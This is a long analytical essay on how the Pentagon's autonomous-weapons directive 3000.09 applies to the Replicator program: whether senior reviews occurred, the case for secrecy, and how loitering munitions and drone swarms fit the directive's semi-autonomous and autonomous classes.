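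Kumar explained that the policy does not say "that there needs to be a human in the loop", but that there must be human judgment in how the military deploys these weapons. This matches the directive's text. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department official who told a reporter in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The official was wrong about the directive if "in the loop" has its usual meaning, that a person selects or approves each target. If it means only that a person switches the weapon on, the statement is compatible with fully autonomous attack.

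Admiral Samuel Paparo, then commander of the Pacific Fleet, said at the same summit that the more offensive an operation is, the more accountability it needs, and that defenders should rely more on machines. The directive's exemptions follow roughly the same principle. Paparo also said that human oversight must back up the systems when they take lives. However, a person who can call off an attack provides a kind of oversight even if they didn't choose the target.

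### Whether any weapon has gone through the review

The last clear public answer came in March 2019, when the Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. The directive was then more than six years old. Breaking Defense concluded that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review, or the department had waived it for those that did. Scharre's criticism of the 2012 text suggests a third possibility. If nothing in the buying process made officials ask whether a weapon needed review, one that did need it could have gone unreviewed.

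After the directive was reissued in January 2023, officials stopped saying whether any weapon had been through the review. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop in September 2023 that the department could not comment on the review process "with regard to any particular weapon system". DefenseScoop then asked whether the department had assessed any autonomous weapon at all, and whether silence was official policy. The spokesperson repeated the earlier answer and gave no reason. This did not really address the first question, which the department could have answered without identifying a weapon. The 2019 spokesperson had answered much the same question.

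At a technology conference in August 2023, a senior department expert on autonomy and AI, whom DefenseScoop does not name, said, "We have started that [3000.09] process." The expert added that the details were classified and that the department was putting the new version's rigor into practice. This is the nearest thing to a disclosure on the public record, but it is hard to interpret. The expert may have meant that three officials were reviewing a weapon. The remark could also refer to the new working group, which had begun to advise program offices on whether their weapons needed review. The expert did not mention Replicator, and the remark does not show that any review was completed.

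The timing makes the change from "none" to "no comment" weaker evidence that reviews had begun. An official had already declined to discuss individual weapons on January 30, 2023, five days after the new text took effect, which left almost no time to complete a review under it. The department may have completed one under the old text between 2019 and 2023. It may equally have become more guarded because autonomous weapons were attracting more attention.

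Since then, no official seems to have publicly identified a completed senior review or said how many have been completed, for Replicator or any other weapon. In June 2026 the department was still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A classified review could have taken place without any announcement.

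Two former officials, Kumar and T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase of Replicator at the Defense Innovation Unit, spoke about the program at length on August 21, 2025, the month of its deadline. In the transcript, Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), neither mentions a completed review. Allen said he was "not particularly worried about Terminators" because policy would still require commanders to exercise appropriate human judgment. He thought the decision to send a weapon to kill a tank would matter more as machines took over the killing itself. On that view, commanders exercise judgment at launch, so the use of a weapon could involve human judgment even if the weapon then selected its own tank.

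Kumar was asked which future drone capabilities might be achievable in five to ten years, such as a network of uncrewed systems to shoot down artillery fire over Seoul. She thought the technology was feasible and expected organizational and human questions to take longest. One item she listed was to "work through the autonomy policy directive". This suggests that she saw applying the directive to more ambitious systems as unfinished work. It does not show that Replicator's own weapons still had to go through the directive, because she was talking about weapons that did not yet exist.

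Hicks and Sherman's history of Replicator, published in June 2026, does not discuss the directive. This is a little surprising, since they describe many other obstacles in detail, including the discovery that the Defense Innovation Unit had no authority to classify information. If several weapons had needed the signatures of two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman within months, one might expect them to mention it. But the account is abridged, and the Pentagon's security office checked it before publication. The omission is at most weak evidence that the senior review took little of the team's time.

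### Public Citizen's demand for a plain answer

Public Citizen and thirteen other groups, including Win Without War and the American Friends Service Committee, wrote to Austin and Hicks on March 26, 2024. They argued that the phrase "not synonymous" left the main question open and that this was "no place for strategic ambiguity". They wrote that autonomous weapons are dehumanizing whether or not a person is "ultimately" responsible for the use of force. They considered swarms especially risky because autonomous systems may behave unpredictably when networked. They also feared that uncertainty about the US position could itself set off an arms race.

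Besides seeking a clear answer, the groups asked the department to oppose autonomous weapons altogether or, if it would not, to state that Replicator would not use them.

They were right about the ambiguity. Neither Hicks's remark nor Kumar's, a month before the letter, made clear whether Replicator included autonomous weapons. But the pledge they asked for would have ruled out supervised defensive guns as well as drones that hunt for targets, because the directive counts both as autonomous weapons. Six months later, Austin made defense against small drones the second phase of Replicator, and such guns are an obvious choice for that job. The department could hardly have given the pledge without giving up automatic defenses or adding an exception for them.

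Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) had made a narrower request, asking the department to make its reviews under the directive transparent and to limit waivers. This would have been harder to refuse, since the department could at least make its reviews transparent without giving up any weapon.

### The case for silence

Hicks told reporters on November 21, 2023, that she was reluctant to name Replicator systems because the program's operational goal was "to create dilemmas for China" (Defense Writers Group, 2023). She expected to choose the first batch three weeks later but said the department might never announce its selections. Congress would get the details in classified sessions.

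Hicks and Sherman write that they thought announcing a goal and a date would help deter China, while releasing details would help China steal designs or prepare defenses. They had evidence that Beijing was paying attention. Within days of the launch, Chinese state television ran a program on Replicator that featured a hologram of Hicks, and it marked the first anniversary with a half-hour special. The department also checked companies' cyber defenses before naming them, because it assumed hackers would target any firm it linked to the initiative.

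Officials have not publicly applied this argument to the senior review, but it is fairly persuasive there too. If Chinese planners don't know whether a particular drone passed the review or was exempt from it, they have to prepare for both possibilities. If the department announced that the drone had passed, they would learn that it can probably attack without an operator's help, and they could invest in decoys to mislead its sensors. If they learned instead that it was exempt because an operator picks every target, they would have more reason to jam the link between the operator and the drone.

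Secrecy about the number of reviews also works only if officials decline to give it every time. If they say "none" when the number is zero and refuse to comment otherwise, a refusal reveals that there has been at least one review. This is probably the best defense of the refusals in 2023, although the department had already weakened it by answering in 2019.

These are good reasons not to say which weapons the officials reviewed, but much weaker reasons to withhold a total for the whole department. China would learn very little about any one drone from a total published once a year, after a delay. The department did something similar with Replicator's budget in March 2024, when Hicks announced the overall cost but kept the individual budget lines secret. She and Sherman now think that announcing the cost earlier might have prevented some of the criticism. Hicks also acknowledged to the reporters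 in November 2023 that "the department does overclassify". When the department reissued the directive, it described itself as a "transparent global leader" on military autonomy (Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*), which is hard to reconcile with declining to say whether it had ever used the directive's main safeguard.

Classified briefings answer part of this objection. Hicks said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon No. 2 Hicks defends her Replicator drone initiative after Hill scrutiny* that the department had given "nearly 40 Hill briefings" on Replicator between October 2023 and August 2024. Members of Congress may well know how many Replicator weapons went to review. But officials have not said whether the briefings covered the directive, and voters cannot judge answers they are not allowed to hear. U.S. Congress' *National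 Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* has since addressed notifying Congress of waivers, which does not by itself inform the public.

### What it means to follow the directive

Hicks and Kumar's assurances in these remarks roughly amount to saying that Replicator complies with the directive, though they did not use those exact words. That could be true however many reviews took place, because the directive allows exemptions and waivers as well as approvals. The table shows four things that could have happened to Replicator's armed systems by the time they were fielded, assuming the services met the ordinary rules on testing, training and legal review.

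| What happened | Completed senior reviews | Did the department follow the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Three officials approved every weapon | One for each weapon | Yes |
| The services correctly found every weapon exempt | None | Yes |
| The Deputy Secretary validly waived the review for every weapon | None | Yes |
| A service fielded a weapon that needed review, with no approval or waiver | None for that weapon | No |

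An official could therefore truthfully say that Replicator followed the directive whether every weapon had been through the review or none had. The total number of weapons reviewed, which critics want, would not settle whether it did. If the total were zero, the services might have correctly classified every drone as not needing review, or one service might have broken the rule.

To tell these cases apart, someone outside the buying organization would need to know how many armed systems there were and why each avoided review. For example, the department could state that, of ten weapons, the services had found eight exempt as semi-autonomous and one exempt as a supervised defense, and that three officials had approved the tenth. (These numbers are invented.) Congress or an inspector general could check such a statement against the services' records without the department naming any drones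 publicly.

One reason to want that check is an October 2026 report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office. It found that Pentagon weapons and other projects with AI did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included weapons with target recognition. Those guidelines are separate from the directive, so the finding does not show that any service skipped a senior review.

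## How loitering munitions are classified

Even without the services' records, outsiders can compare the published functions of Replicator's two confirmed loitering munitions, the Switchblade 600 and the Altius-600, with the directive's definitions. Both munitions can fly and track objects by themselves, so their classification depends on whether a person or software chooses the target.

### One attack, step by step

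Suppose soldiers launch a loitering munition at a tank behind a hill. The munition flies to the area and scans the ground with its cameras. Someone watching the video, or software on board, detects an object that may be a tank. A person or the software then selects that object as the target, and the munition either dives on it or breaks off the attack.

| Step | What happens | May a machine do it in a semi-autonomous weapon? |
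|---|---|---|
| Launch | The crew fires the munition | The definitions cover only what follows activation |
| Transit | The munition flies to the area | Yes |
| Search | Cameras or a seeker scan the area | Yes |
| Detection | Software finds, identifies and tracks possible targets and points them out | Yes |
| Selection | Someone or something chooses what to attack | No, an operator must do it |
| Terminal guidance | The munition steers itself into the chosen target | Yes |
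| Strike or abort | The munition hits or breaks off | Yes, and the definition does not require a way to abort |

Most of these permissions come from the Department of Defense's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which includes an open-ended list of permitted functions. One listed function is the "timing of when to fire", which for a loitering munition presumably means when it dives.

The directive's text separates detection from selection less clearly than the table does. Software may identify "potential targets", but the directive defines target selection as the "identification" of a target "for engagement". A program that draws a box around a tank on a screen and labels it has identified a potential target. If the munition attacks the tank without waiting for human approval, the program has selected the target, even though the image recognition can be exactly the same in both cases.

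An operator can also select the target before launch. A soldier with a Javelin chooses the tank before firing. The operator of an anti-ship missile may choose a ship from a patrol aircraft's report and let the missile search for it. Both weapons can be semi-autonomous, although the longer the gap between the choice and the strike, the less the operator knows about what the weapon will find.

A weapon can be semi-autonomous even if nobody can call off the attack. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office oversaw the directive's 2023 rewrite, gives the example of a radar-homing missile in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Schneider. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead fires the missile. It later switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, with no human control after launch. Horowitz counts the missile as semi-autonomous, though he acknowledges that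 the radar might be on top of a school.

### The Switchblade 600

AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600* (2024), a data sheet from March 2024, describes the munition around the time Replicator was buying it. The munition has a turret with daylight and infrared sensors, flies for more than 40 minutes and carries an anti-armor warhead. The operator controls it from a touch-screen tablet with "Tap-to-Target" guidance. The sheet does not list automatic target recognition.

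*AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (ASDNews, 2020), the company's original announcement, describes the intended attack sequence. The munition flies to the target area and makes several "confirmatory orbits" before it attacks. An operator who sees non-combatants near the target can abort the attack with a "wave-off" command, then send the munition back to the same target or to another. The announcement also describes a choice between piloting the missile "manually or autonomously", but autonomy in flying has no effect on the weapon's class.

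Two Army accounts from September 2025 match this description. *Potent anti-armor munition integrated into MQ-9 at Yuma Proving Ground* (Schauer, 2025) describes two test launches of a Switchblade 600 from an MQ-9 Reaper, a much larger drone, against a T-72 tank. An operator steered the munition by satellite link while the Reaper relayed live video, and the munition circled the tank for confirmation before its final dash. *Army's 1st Cavalry Division Conducts First Switchblade 600 Live-Fire Exercise* (Ashley, 2025) describes soldiers firing the weapon at Fort Hood after a five-day course. A supervisor from the manufacturer said the operator uses the cameras "to identify, select and engage the target", and Specialist Drake Cross, one of the soldiers, said that after locking on to a target "you can adjust right up until impact".

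In a Just Security article on the directive's definitions, Noah Tan gives a slightly different account of earlier Switchblade 600s, writing that operators had to give up control at the final dive. This difference does not affect the weapon's class, because the operator has chosen the target by then. It would, however, prevent the operator from calling off the strike if a civilian came into view during the dive.

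The supervisor at Fort Hood also called the Switchblade "a remote-controlled missile", but "semi-autonomous" fits better because, according to Tan, even the earlier versions could pursue a selected target by themselves. If the Switchblade were only remote-controlled, the directive might not apply, since paragraph 1.1.b.(4) excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand.

Army budget documents also use the term, describing the Low Altitude Stalking and Strike Ordnance program as a family of "semi-autonomous (human-in-the-loop)" aircraft. The Army picked the Switchblade 600 as the first of them, according to DefenseScoop's *Army requesting more than $120M for LASSO kamikaze drones in fiscal 2025*. According to the documents, soldiers can abort an attack if, for example, the enemy is using human shields. The following year's documents also describe the ability to abort, as reported in DefenseScoop's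 *Army's fiscal 2026 budget proposal aims to equip infantry brigades*. A budget request is not a formal determination under the directive, but the Army's description is consistent with the maker's documents and with what soldiers did on the range, so the semi-autonomous label looks right for the version sold in 2024.

**Target recognition in Block 2.** AeroVironment has since added software that could automate more of the targeting process. *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025), the company's September data sheet, advertises an onboard processor that can "autonomously detect and classify" vehicles, aircraft and vessels. It still lists tap-to-target guidance and the wave-off. In the table above, the new functions count as detection, which software may perform.

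AeroVironment's product page, *Switchblade 600 Block 2*, goes further. It adds "personnel" to the things the munition can classify and advertises electronics that enable it to "detect, classify, and engage" targets. Read literally, this could describe an autonomous mode, and if the munition chose people as its targets, none of the exemptions from senior review would cover it. But the page also refers to operators who "control and engage targets", and it calls the software "automatic" target recognition in one place and "aided" in another. "Aided" usually means that the software helps a person recognize a target. A description of the same family of munitions in Seapower lists only detection, classification, localization and tracking. Most likely, the operator still taps the target and "engage" is marketing language, but an advertisement can't establish that the munition lacks a mode for attacking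 without a tap.

The Block 2 data sheet is dated a month after Replicator's August 2025 deadline, so the Switchblades delivered by then were probably an earlier version. The Army has since ordered Block 2 as part of a $186 million purchase, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army picks AV's Switchblade 400 for new strike drone program* (2026). Anyone classifying the Switchblade 600 therefore has to specify the version.

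### The Altius-600

The Altius-600 drone can carry a camera, a radio relay, a decoy payload or a warhead. The armed version is called the Altius-600M. The Department of Defense announcement does not use that name, but Shephard Media's *Second tranche of UAVs for Replicator programme announced* (2024) identifies the Replicator purchase as the 600M.

Anduril demonstrated the two versions together at EDGE23, a 2023 Army exercise. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Anduril Demonstrates Lattice for Mission Autonomy at US Army EDGE23 Exercise* (2023), another company's drone first picked up signals that might come from air defense radars. Anduril's Lattice software then sent an Altius-600 with sensors and an armed Altius-600M to search more closely. Once the two drones had positively identified a missile site, a soldier designated it "hostile" and authorized the 600M to strike. The software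 sent the Altius-600 to check the damage without waiting for an order.

The software handled many tasks here, including deciding which drones should look where, but a soldier chose the missile site, so the attack was semi-autonomous under the directive. Anduril described the same division of labor in The War Zone's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024). The operator keeps "custody of key decisions", including the order to strike, after which "terminal mission execution is managed by the platform's onboard software".

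The same article quotes Anduril's promise that the operator keeps "decisive control over tasking and terminal execution" without "the repercussions of fire and forget". This seems inconsistent with software managing the final phase, unless the operator can still call off the munition. Anduril implies that the operator can, but the account of EDGE23 does not include an attack that a soldier ordered and then called off.

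| | Switchblade 600 | Altius-600M |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator works from | Live video (Army test) | Sensor data that identified a missile site (exercise) |
| When the operator chooses the target | In flight, after seeing it (Army accounts) | In flight, after identification (exercise) |
| Calling off the strike | Wave-off available in flight (Army accounts) | Implied by the maker |
| Target recognition | Advertised for Block 2 from 2025 | Advertised since 2022 |

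The evidence for the Altius is weaker, because most of it comes from its maker. When Anduril introduced the armed versions in 2022, it said that Altius had demonstrated "autonomous coordinated strike, target recognition and collaborative teaming", according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*. "Autonomous coordinated strike" could mean only that several drones time their arrival at a target a person has chosen, or that they also choose the target, which would make them autonomous weapons.

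Another reason to be careful with advertised functions is that they may not work. People close to Ukraine's military told Michigan Public (2024) off the record that many new AI weapons, from a range of companies, had not performed as advertised. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, acknowledged the difficulties but thought the company could overcome them. A recognition function that fails in combat can still put a weapon in the autonomous class if the weapon can use it to choose and attack a target. Poor performance would not exempt the weapon from review, but it would give the three officials a reason to refuse approval.

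### Three orders against landing craft

The same munition can be semi-autonomous under one order and autonomous under another. Suppose enemy landing craft are approaching an island, and a soldier has a loitering munition whose software reliably recognizes them.

Suppose a soldier flies a loitering munition out, sees several craft on the video and taps one, which the munition then follows and hits. The munition is semi-autonomous because an operator has selected an individual target. It would still be semi-autonomous if software had found all the craft and suggested which one to hit.

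**One flotilla.** A patrol aircraft reports eight landing craft sailing together, 40 kilometers out. The soldier decides to attack that flotilla and sends the munition to it. On arrival, the munition picks one of the eight and strikes. This is semi-autonomous too, because a particular flotilla is a specific target group. The munition can decide which of the eight to hit, since a machine may rank targets that an operator has selected. (Dividing the eight among several munitions is harder to classify.)

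A soldier marks a box of sea ten kilometers on each side and orders a loitering munition to attack any landing craft it finds there. Nobody has reported any craft in the box. The munition searches for half an hour, finds one and strikes it. This use is autonomous because the soldier chose only an area and a type of target, and the munition itself identified the craft it hit.

All three orders could result in the same munition sinking the same craft. The area order might even be the safest, if the area contains no fishing boats and the software is good. The directive classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon chooses the target, not by how likely the weapon is to hit the wrong thing. The review exists partly to find out whether a weapon that chooses its own targets does so reliably.

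Horowitz gave Schneider an example similar to the area order, in which a munition flies to an area, switches on its seeker and checks one image after another until it finds a Russian tank. The idea is older than the directive. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System was a small American cruise missile meant to circle a battlefield looking for things that resembled targets. The Pentagon canceled it in 2005, partly over doubts about its reliability and legality, according to Gubrud (2015).

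A munition built to carry out the area order would normally need senior review. But if the island held a staffed base, and an operator could stop the munition's attack in time, the service might argue that the munition was exempt under paragraph 1.2.d.(2) because it was defending the base against a time-critical attack. Landing craft count as "materiel" targets because they are equipment, even when they are full of soldiers. The argument is weaker for craft 40 kilometers away, because the exemption covers only "local" defense.

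If the munition can carry out all three orders, its classification depends on whether it counts as "intended" to function in the area mode. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons raises the same problem.

### Seekers that switch on in flight

Under the flotilla order, the munition cannot recognize the particular flotilla that the patrol aircraft reported. It can only go to a place and search for landing craft, and its software may run the same instructions as it would under the area order. The attack is semi-autonomous because the soldier had a particular flotilla in mind and had good reason to expect it, and nothing else, to be there.

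The directive addresses this in its rule on lock-on-after-launch munitions. A unit's tactics and procedures must "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area the seeker covers when it switches on. A unit might fire only on a fresh report of the target's position, set the seeker to switch on late so that it covers a smaller area, or hold fire when other ships are near. A narrow seeker or a better navigation system also makes the basket easier to control. But the same munition could fall outside the rule if a careless unit fired it on an hour-old report in a busy strait.

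The slower a munition flies, the farther its target can move before impact. Suppose a patrol aircraft reports landing craft 40 kilometers from the launcher, traveling at 20 knots (37 kilometers an hour) and able to turn in any direction. A missile flying at 900 kilometers an hour covers that distance in under three minutes. A craft can move about 1.6 kilometers in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 8.5 square kilometers. A Switchblade 600 flying at its loitering speed of 113 kilometers an hour takes 21 minutes. A craft can move 13 kilometers in that time, so the circle covers about 540 square kilometers, more than sixty times the area. The larger circle is more likely to contain a ferry or a different group of landing craft.

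This is a reason to be cautious about applying the rule to loitering munitions. The rule suits a fast missile that switches on its seeker shortly before impact. A loitering munition may search for half an hour, during which new vessels can sail into view, but the rule's wording covers only what is in the basket "when the seeker activates". An official could reasonably read the rule as covering the whole search, since otherwise a munition could switch on its seeker over an empty sea and wait for anything to turn up, which would be equivalent to the area order.

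The rule also uses the word "maximize" without setting a minimum probability. If the best available tactics give only a 60 percent chance that the basket contains only the chosen flotilla, the unit has arguably maximized the probability and met the definition. The munition would still have to satisfy the directive's general requirements on testing and human judgment, and the attack would have to comply with the law of war.

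According to their makers and the Army, the operator of a Switchblade or an Altius chooses the target after the munition or a companion drone has found it, so the classification of these munitions does not depend on this rule. It would depend on the rule if a unit sent them to a reported position and left them to find the target on their own.

### Gubrud's objection

Mark Gubrud, a physicist who campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2015 that the semi-autonomous class includes weapons that in practice choose their own targets. The 2012 version of the directive, then in force, allowed a semi-autonomous weapon to have every technical ability of an autonomous one except target selection. An operator could also select targets before the weapon began to search, so that the weapon "can be sent on a hunting mission". The classification therefore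 depended on what counted as selecting a target, which the directive did very little to explain.

Gubrud's main example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. In a video from its maker, Lockheed Martin, the missile steers around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies its target among nearby ships and plans its approach, all without contact with a human decision maker. Gubrud asked officials at a robotics event whether the missile was an autonomous weapon, and they did not answer. John Markoff of the *New York Times* later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous.

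Gubrud thinks a machine makes a real decision even if a person has chosen the target ship, because the missile can aim only at what its sensors detect. As the missile approaches, its computer compares radar and infrared signals with a database and calculates how well they match. Engineers have to set the threshold for attack below certainty, or the missile would never hit anything. Weather, decoys or a cruise liner in the wrong place can produce a false match, and by then the operator is no longer involved.

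Gubrud proposed a simpler test, under which a weapon is autonomous if it needs no further human intervention to complete an attack, whether or not it is doing what its operator intended. Scharre and Horowitz replied that this would classify homing torpedoes from the Second World War as autonomous weapons, making the whole debate "a lot of fuss for nothing". They preferred to ask whether a human had decided that the particular targets should be attacked. Gubrud answered that the debate was about future weapons, and that a treaty could exempt a list of older types.

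Eight years later the department defined "specific target group", a phrase the 2012 text had used without a definition. Scharre calls this the most significant clarification in the new directive, because it affects what counts as an autonomous weapon. Gubrud had asked, among other things, whether an operator could select targets by type. Under the new definition an operator cannot, so a service can no longer call the area order semi-autonomous by arguing that a person selected "landing craft".

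The new definition does not affect Gubrud's main example, an anti-ship missile. If an operator sends the missile against a particular fleet, the fleet is a specific target group, and the missile may still search for it and pick a ship. The directive also does not specify what act counts as target selection, which could be a commander's decision, a tap on a screen, or a "Go" in answer to the weapon's own suggestion. The 2023 text kept the lock-on-after-launch rule, which Gubrud reads as an implicit admission that such weapons are in fact autonomous.

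Gubrud is right that recognition is a decision and that machines can get it wrong. But his test does not distinguish a missile sent to sink a particular ship, which may hit something else by mistake, from one sent to sink whatever it can find. The difference matters because an operator has judged the first missile's intended target to be lawful and worth attacking. Nobody has made that judgment about any particular ship the second missile might attack. His test would also count a Javelin as autonomous from the moment it left the tube.

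Gubrud's approach has one practical advantage for a program like Replicator, which is that every munition that could finish an attack alone would count as autonomous until someone listed it as an exception. Under the directive, the service buying a munition makes the first judgment about whether it is autonomous. Gubrud also warned about "nearly autonomous" weapons that need only a human "Go", because their owners could easily modify them to attack without it. The Switchblade Block 2, if it works as advertised, may be such a weapon.

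### A formation that scatters

In July 2026, while the Pentagon was revising the directive, Tan wrote that the existing classes were sound but the terms were too loose. He reads "particular formation" and "particular flotilla" as suggesting that an order against "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, and he criticizes the text because it does not define how tightly bound a group must be.

In Tan's example, a brigade launches drones at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is uncertain whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Tan thinks such a search would arguably break the link to the original human judgment, and that if the drones then violated the laws of war, it might be unclear whether the commander who approved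 the attack was responsible.

The same thing could happen with a single munition and the flotilla of eight landing craft. On one reading of the directive, the soldier selected eight particular vessels, which remain selected however far apart they sail. That reading makes sense for a human pilot who has watched them separate. But a munition that arrives later cannot distinguish the flotilla's craft from others, so in practice it would attack any landing craft nearby. The flotilla order would in effect become the area order, although nobody had changed the instructions or the software.

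The limits on time and area in paragraph 1.2.a partly address Tan's concern. If the commander set limits of 15 minutes and two kilometers, the munition should break off or ask the operator before continuing once the flotilla has scattered beyond them. But the directive lets the commander choose the limits, and loose enough limits would permit the search that worries Tan.

A tighter definition could say that a selection lapses once the group has dispersed or the operator's information has passed a certain age. No single age limit would suit both tanks and ships, so the department would probably have to set one for each type of weapon. Gubrud suggests in his article that an operator should instead have to act whenever a weapon must decide if a sensor image is the selected target or a new one. He would also have the weapon keep an encrypted record of the decision and the data behind it. Soldiers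 who use the Switchblade as the Army describes already take the first step, since they look at the target again when the munition arrives and before they attack. The rule would constrain them only if they wanted to send the munition somewhere they could not watch.

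## How swarming drones are classified

The class of a drone swarm depends on how far its software may go in choosing what the drones attack. Software has to divide up the work because an operator with a hundred drones cannot look at each target again through a camera before the drone dives, as a soldier with one loitering munition can.

### What swarm software does

Suppose three drones detect the same ship from different sides. Each reports a slightly different position, and the software has to determine that the reports describe one ship. It then keeps a single entry for the ship, called a track, on a list that all the drones share, and updates it as new reports come in.

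The software uses the list to give each drone a task, such as searching, relaying messages or attacking a particular track. If the enemy shoots down a drone, the software can pass its task to another. Drone light shows look similar, but their drones typically follow pre-programmed routes under central control (DroneDJ, 2026), while drones in a military swarm have to share information and adapt.

The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon perform tasks such as finding, identifying and tracking possible targets. A swarm is harder to classify when it assigns one of its drones to attack something, because that may count as selecting a target.

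### The software Replicator bought

On November 20, 2024, the Defense Innovation Unit announced the winners of two software competitions for Replicator. Breaking Defense's *DIU picks 7 companies to support Replicator autonomy, C2 efforts* (2024) gives the number of bidders but notes that the unit did not disclose contract values or timelines.

| | Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT) | Opportunistic, Resilient & Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology (ORIENT) |
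|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Coordinate large swarms automatically | Keep drones and operators connected under jamming |
| Proposals | 165, from 132 companies | 130, from 119 companies |
| Winners | Anduril, L3Harris, Swarm Aero | Viasat, Aalyria, Higher Ground, IoT/AI |

ACT matters more for classification. Its July 2024 solicitation asked for software that could combine the targets detected by different sensors into a single track, manage and prioritize missions, and let people control hundreds of vehicles through one interface, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIU Solicits Tech Proposals for Autonomous Collaborative Teaming*. The unit's announcement, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils winners of Replicator software contracts*, described coordinating "hundreds or thousands of uncrewed assets" to improve "their lethality and efficiency". L3Harris was to build a user interface and collaborative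 autonomy software and fit the parts together, Army Technology reported. Anduril was to supply its Lattice software, which it said would coordinate thousands of machines even without communications or satellite navigation (ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024)).

ORIENT was meant to provide a network through which operators could direct and redirect drones in real time, with a focus on naval operations in the Pacific, and the unit preferred equipment that could join and leave the network automatically, according to Defense Daily. A link that lets an operator redirect a drone in flight can also carry a query about a new target from the drone's software to the operator.

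The demonstrations companies have described were much smaller than these goals. Anduril told Defense One (*DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms*, 2024) that Navy operators had used Lattice to connect "more than a dozen" uncrewed systems and data feeds in an exercise called Integrated Battle Problem 24.1. In another exercise, Desert Guardian 1.0, Lattice combined data from ten sensor teams to detect threats faster. These company figures show that the software can merge information from a modest number of sources, but they provide little evidence about whether it can safely divide targets among hundreds of armed drones. Anduril's third example was the Army's EDGE23 exercise, in which one soldier managed several drones that found and destroyed a missile site.

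### Swarm projects since January 2026

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, issued by the Department of War (2026), set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". In one of them, Swarm Forge, combat units and technology companies are to try out new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.)

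A Swarm Forge solicitation with an April 2026 deadline asked companies to fly at least four small drones at once on autonomous missions. According to MeriTalk, the missions included "Find, Fix, Finish", which means locating a target, pinpointing its position and attacking it. The project as a whole is supposed to work under "meaningful human command", but a commander can be in charge of a swarm whose software picks its own targets, and such a swarm would be an autonomous weapon.

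Companies can demonstrate such a swarm without the directive's fielding approval, because experiments do not count as fielding. But Swarm Forge aims to have complete packages of drones, software and tactics ready for operational units in 90 days or less. A package that selected its own targets would still need fielding approval, an exemption or a waiver before a unit could take it into combat.

The other large project is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a prize challenge worth up to $100 million. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Navy launched it on January 13, 2026. They want software that lets any service member command whole formations in plain English, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026). The challenge has five phases, with later ones covering "target-related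 awareness and sharing" and then "launch to termination", DroneDJ reports. On November 19 the department announced that the program had advanced. An official said it "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations", according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

Plain-English orders could make the directive's classes harder to tell apart. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted operators to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). An operator who points at five ships on a screen and says "sink these" has selected the targets, so the order is semi-autonomous. If the operator instead says "keep landing craft off the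 northern beach", the order is autonomous, because it describes an effect and the software must work out which vessels to attack. A tired operator might not notice the change. The software could prevent this by listing the vessels it proposes to attack and waiting for the operator to confirm them.

Donovan also said that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". That understanding would help an operator stop a bad attack, but an operator can understand a choice without having made it.

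### Eight drones and five vessels

Suppose a patrol aircraft finds five enemy landing craft sailing together. An officer selects that flotilla and sends eight armed drones to attack it. The software puts the five vessels on a shared list and assigns each drone to a vessel.

Eight drones can be assigned to five vessels in 390,625 ways (five choices for each drone), and some are much better than others. Assume that each drone has a 60 percent chance of sinking the vessel it attacks, whatever the others do. If every drone picked a vessel at random, they would sink 3.2 of the five on average, because several drones would often attack the same one. If the software sent two drones at each of three vessels and one at each of the other two, the average would rise to 3.7.

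Suppose the enemy shoots down the two drones that were attacking alone. The remaining six are heading for the same three vessels and would sink 2.5 on average. If the software moves two of them to the vessels that no drone is attacking, the average goes back up to 3.2. An officer could work this out by hand, but not in the few seconds available.

This swarm is semi-autonomous because the officer selected a particular flotilla, which is a specific group of targets. The directive defines target selection as identifying "an individual target or a specific group of targets" for engagement. Software that assigns a drone to one vessel in the flotilla arguably selects an individual target under this definition. But any weapon sent against a group must at some point aim at one of its members. If aiming counted as selection, an operator could never satisfy the definition by selecting a group, which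 the definition allows. The directive also lets a machine rank targets that an operator has selected.

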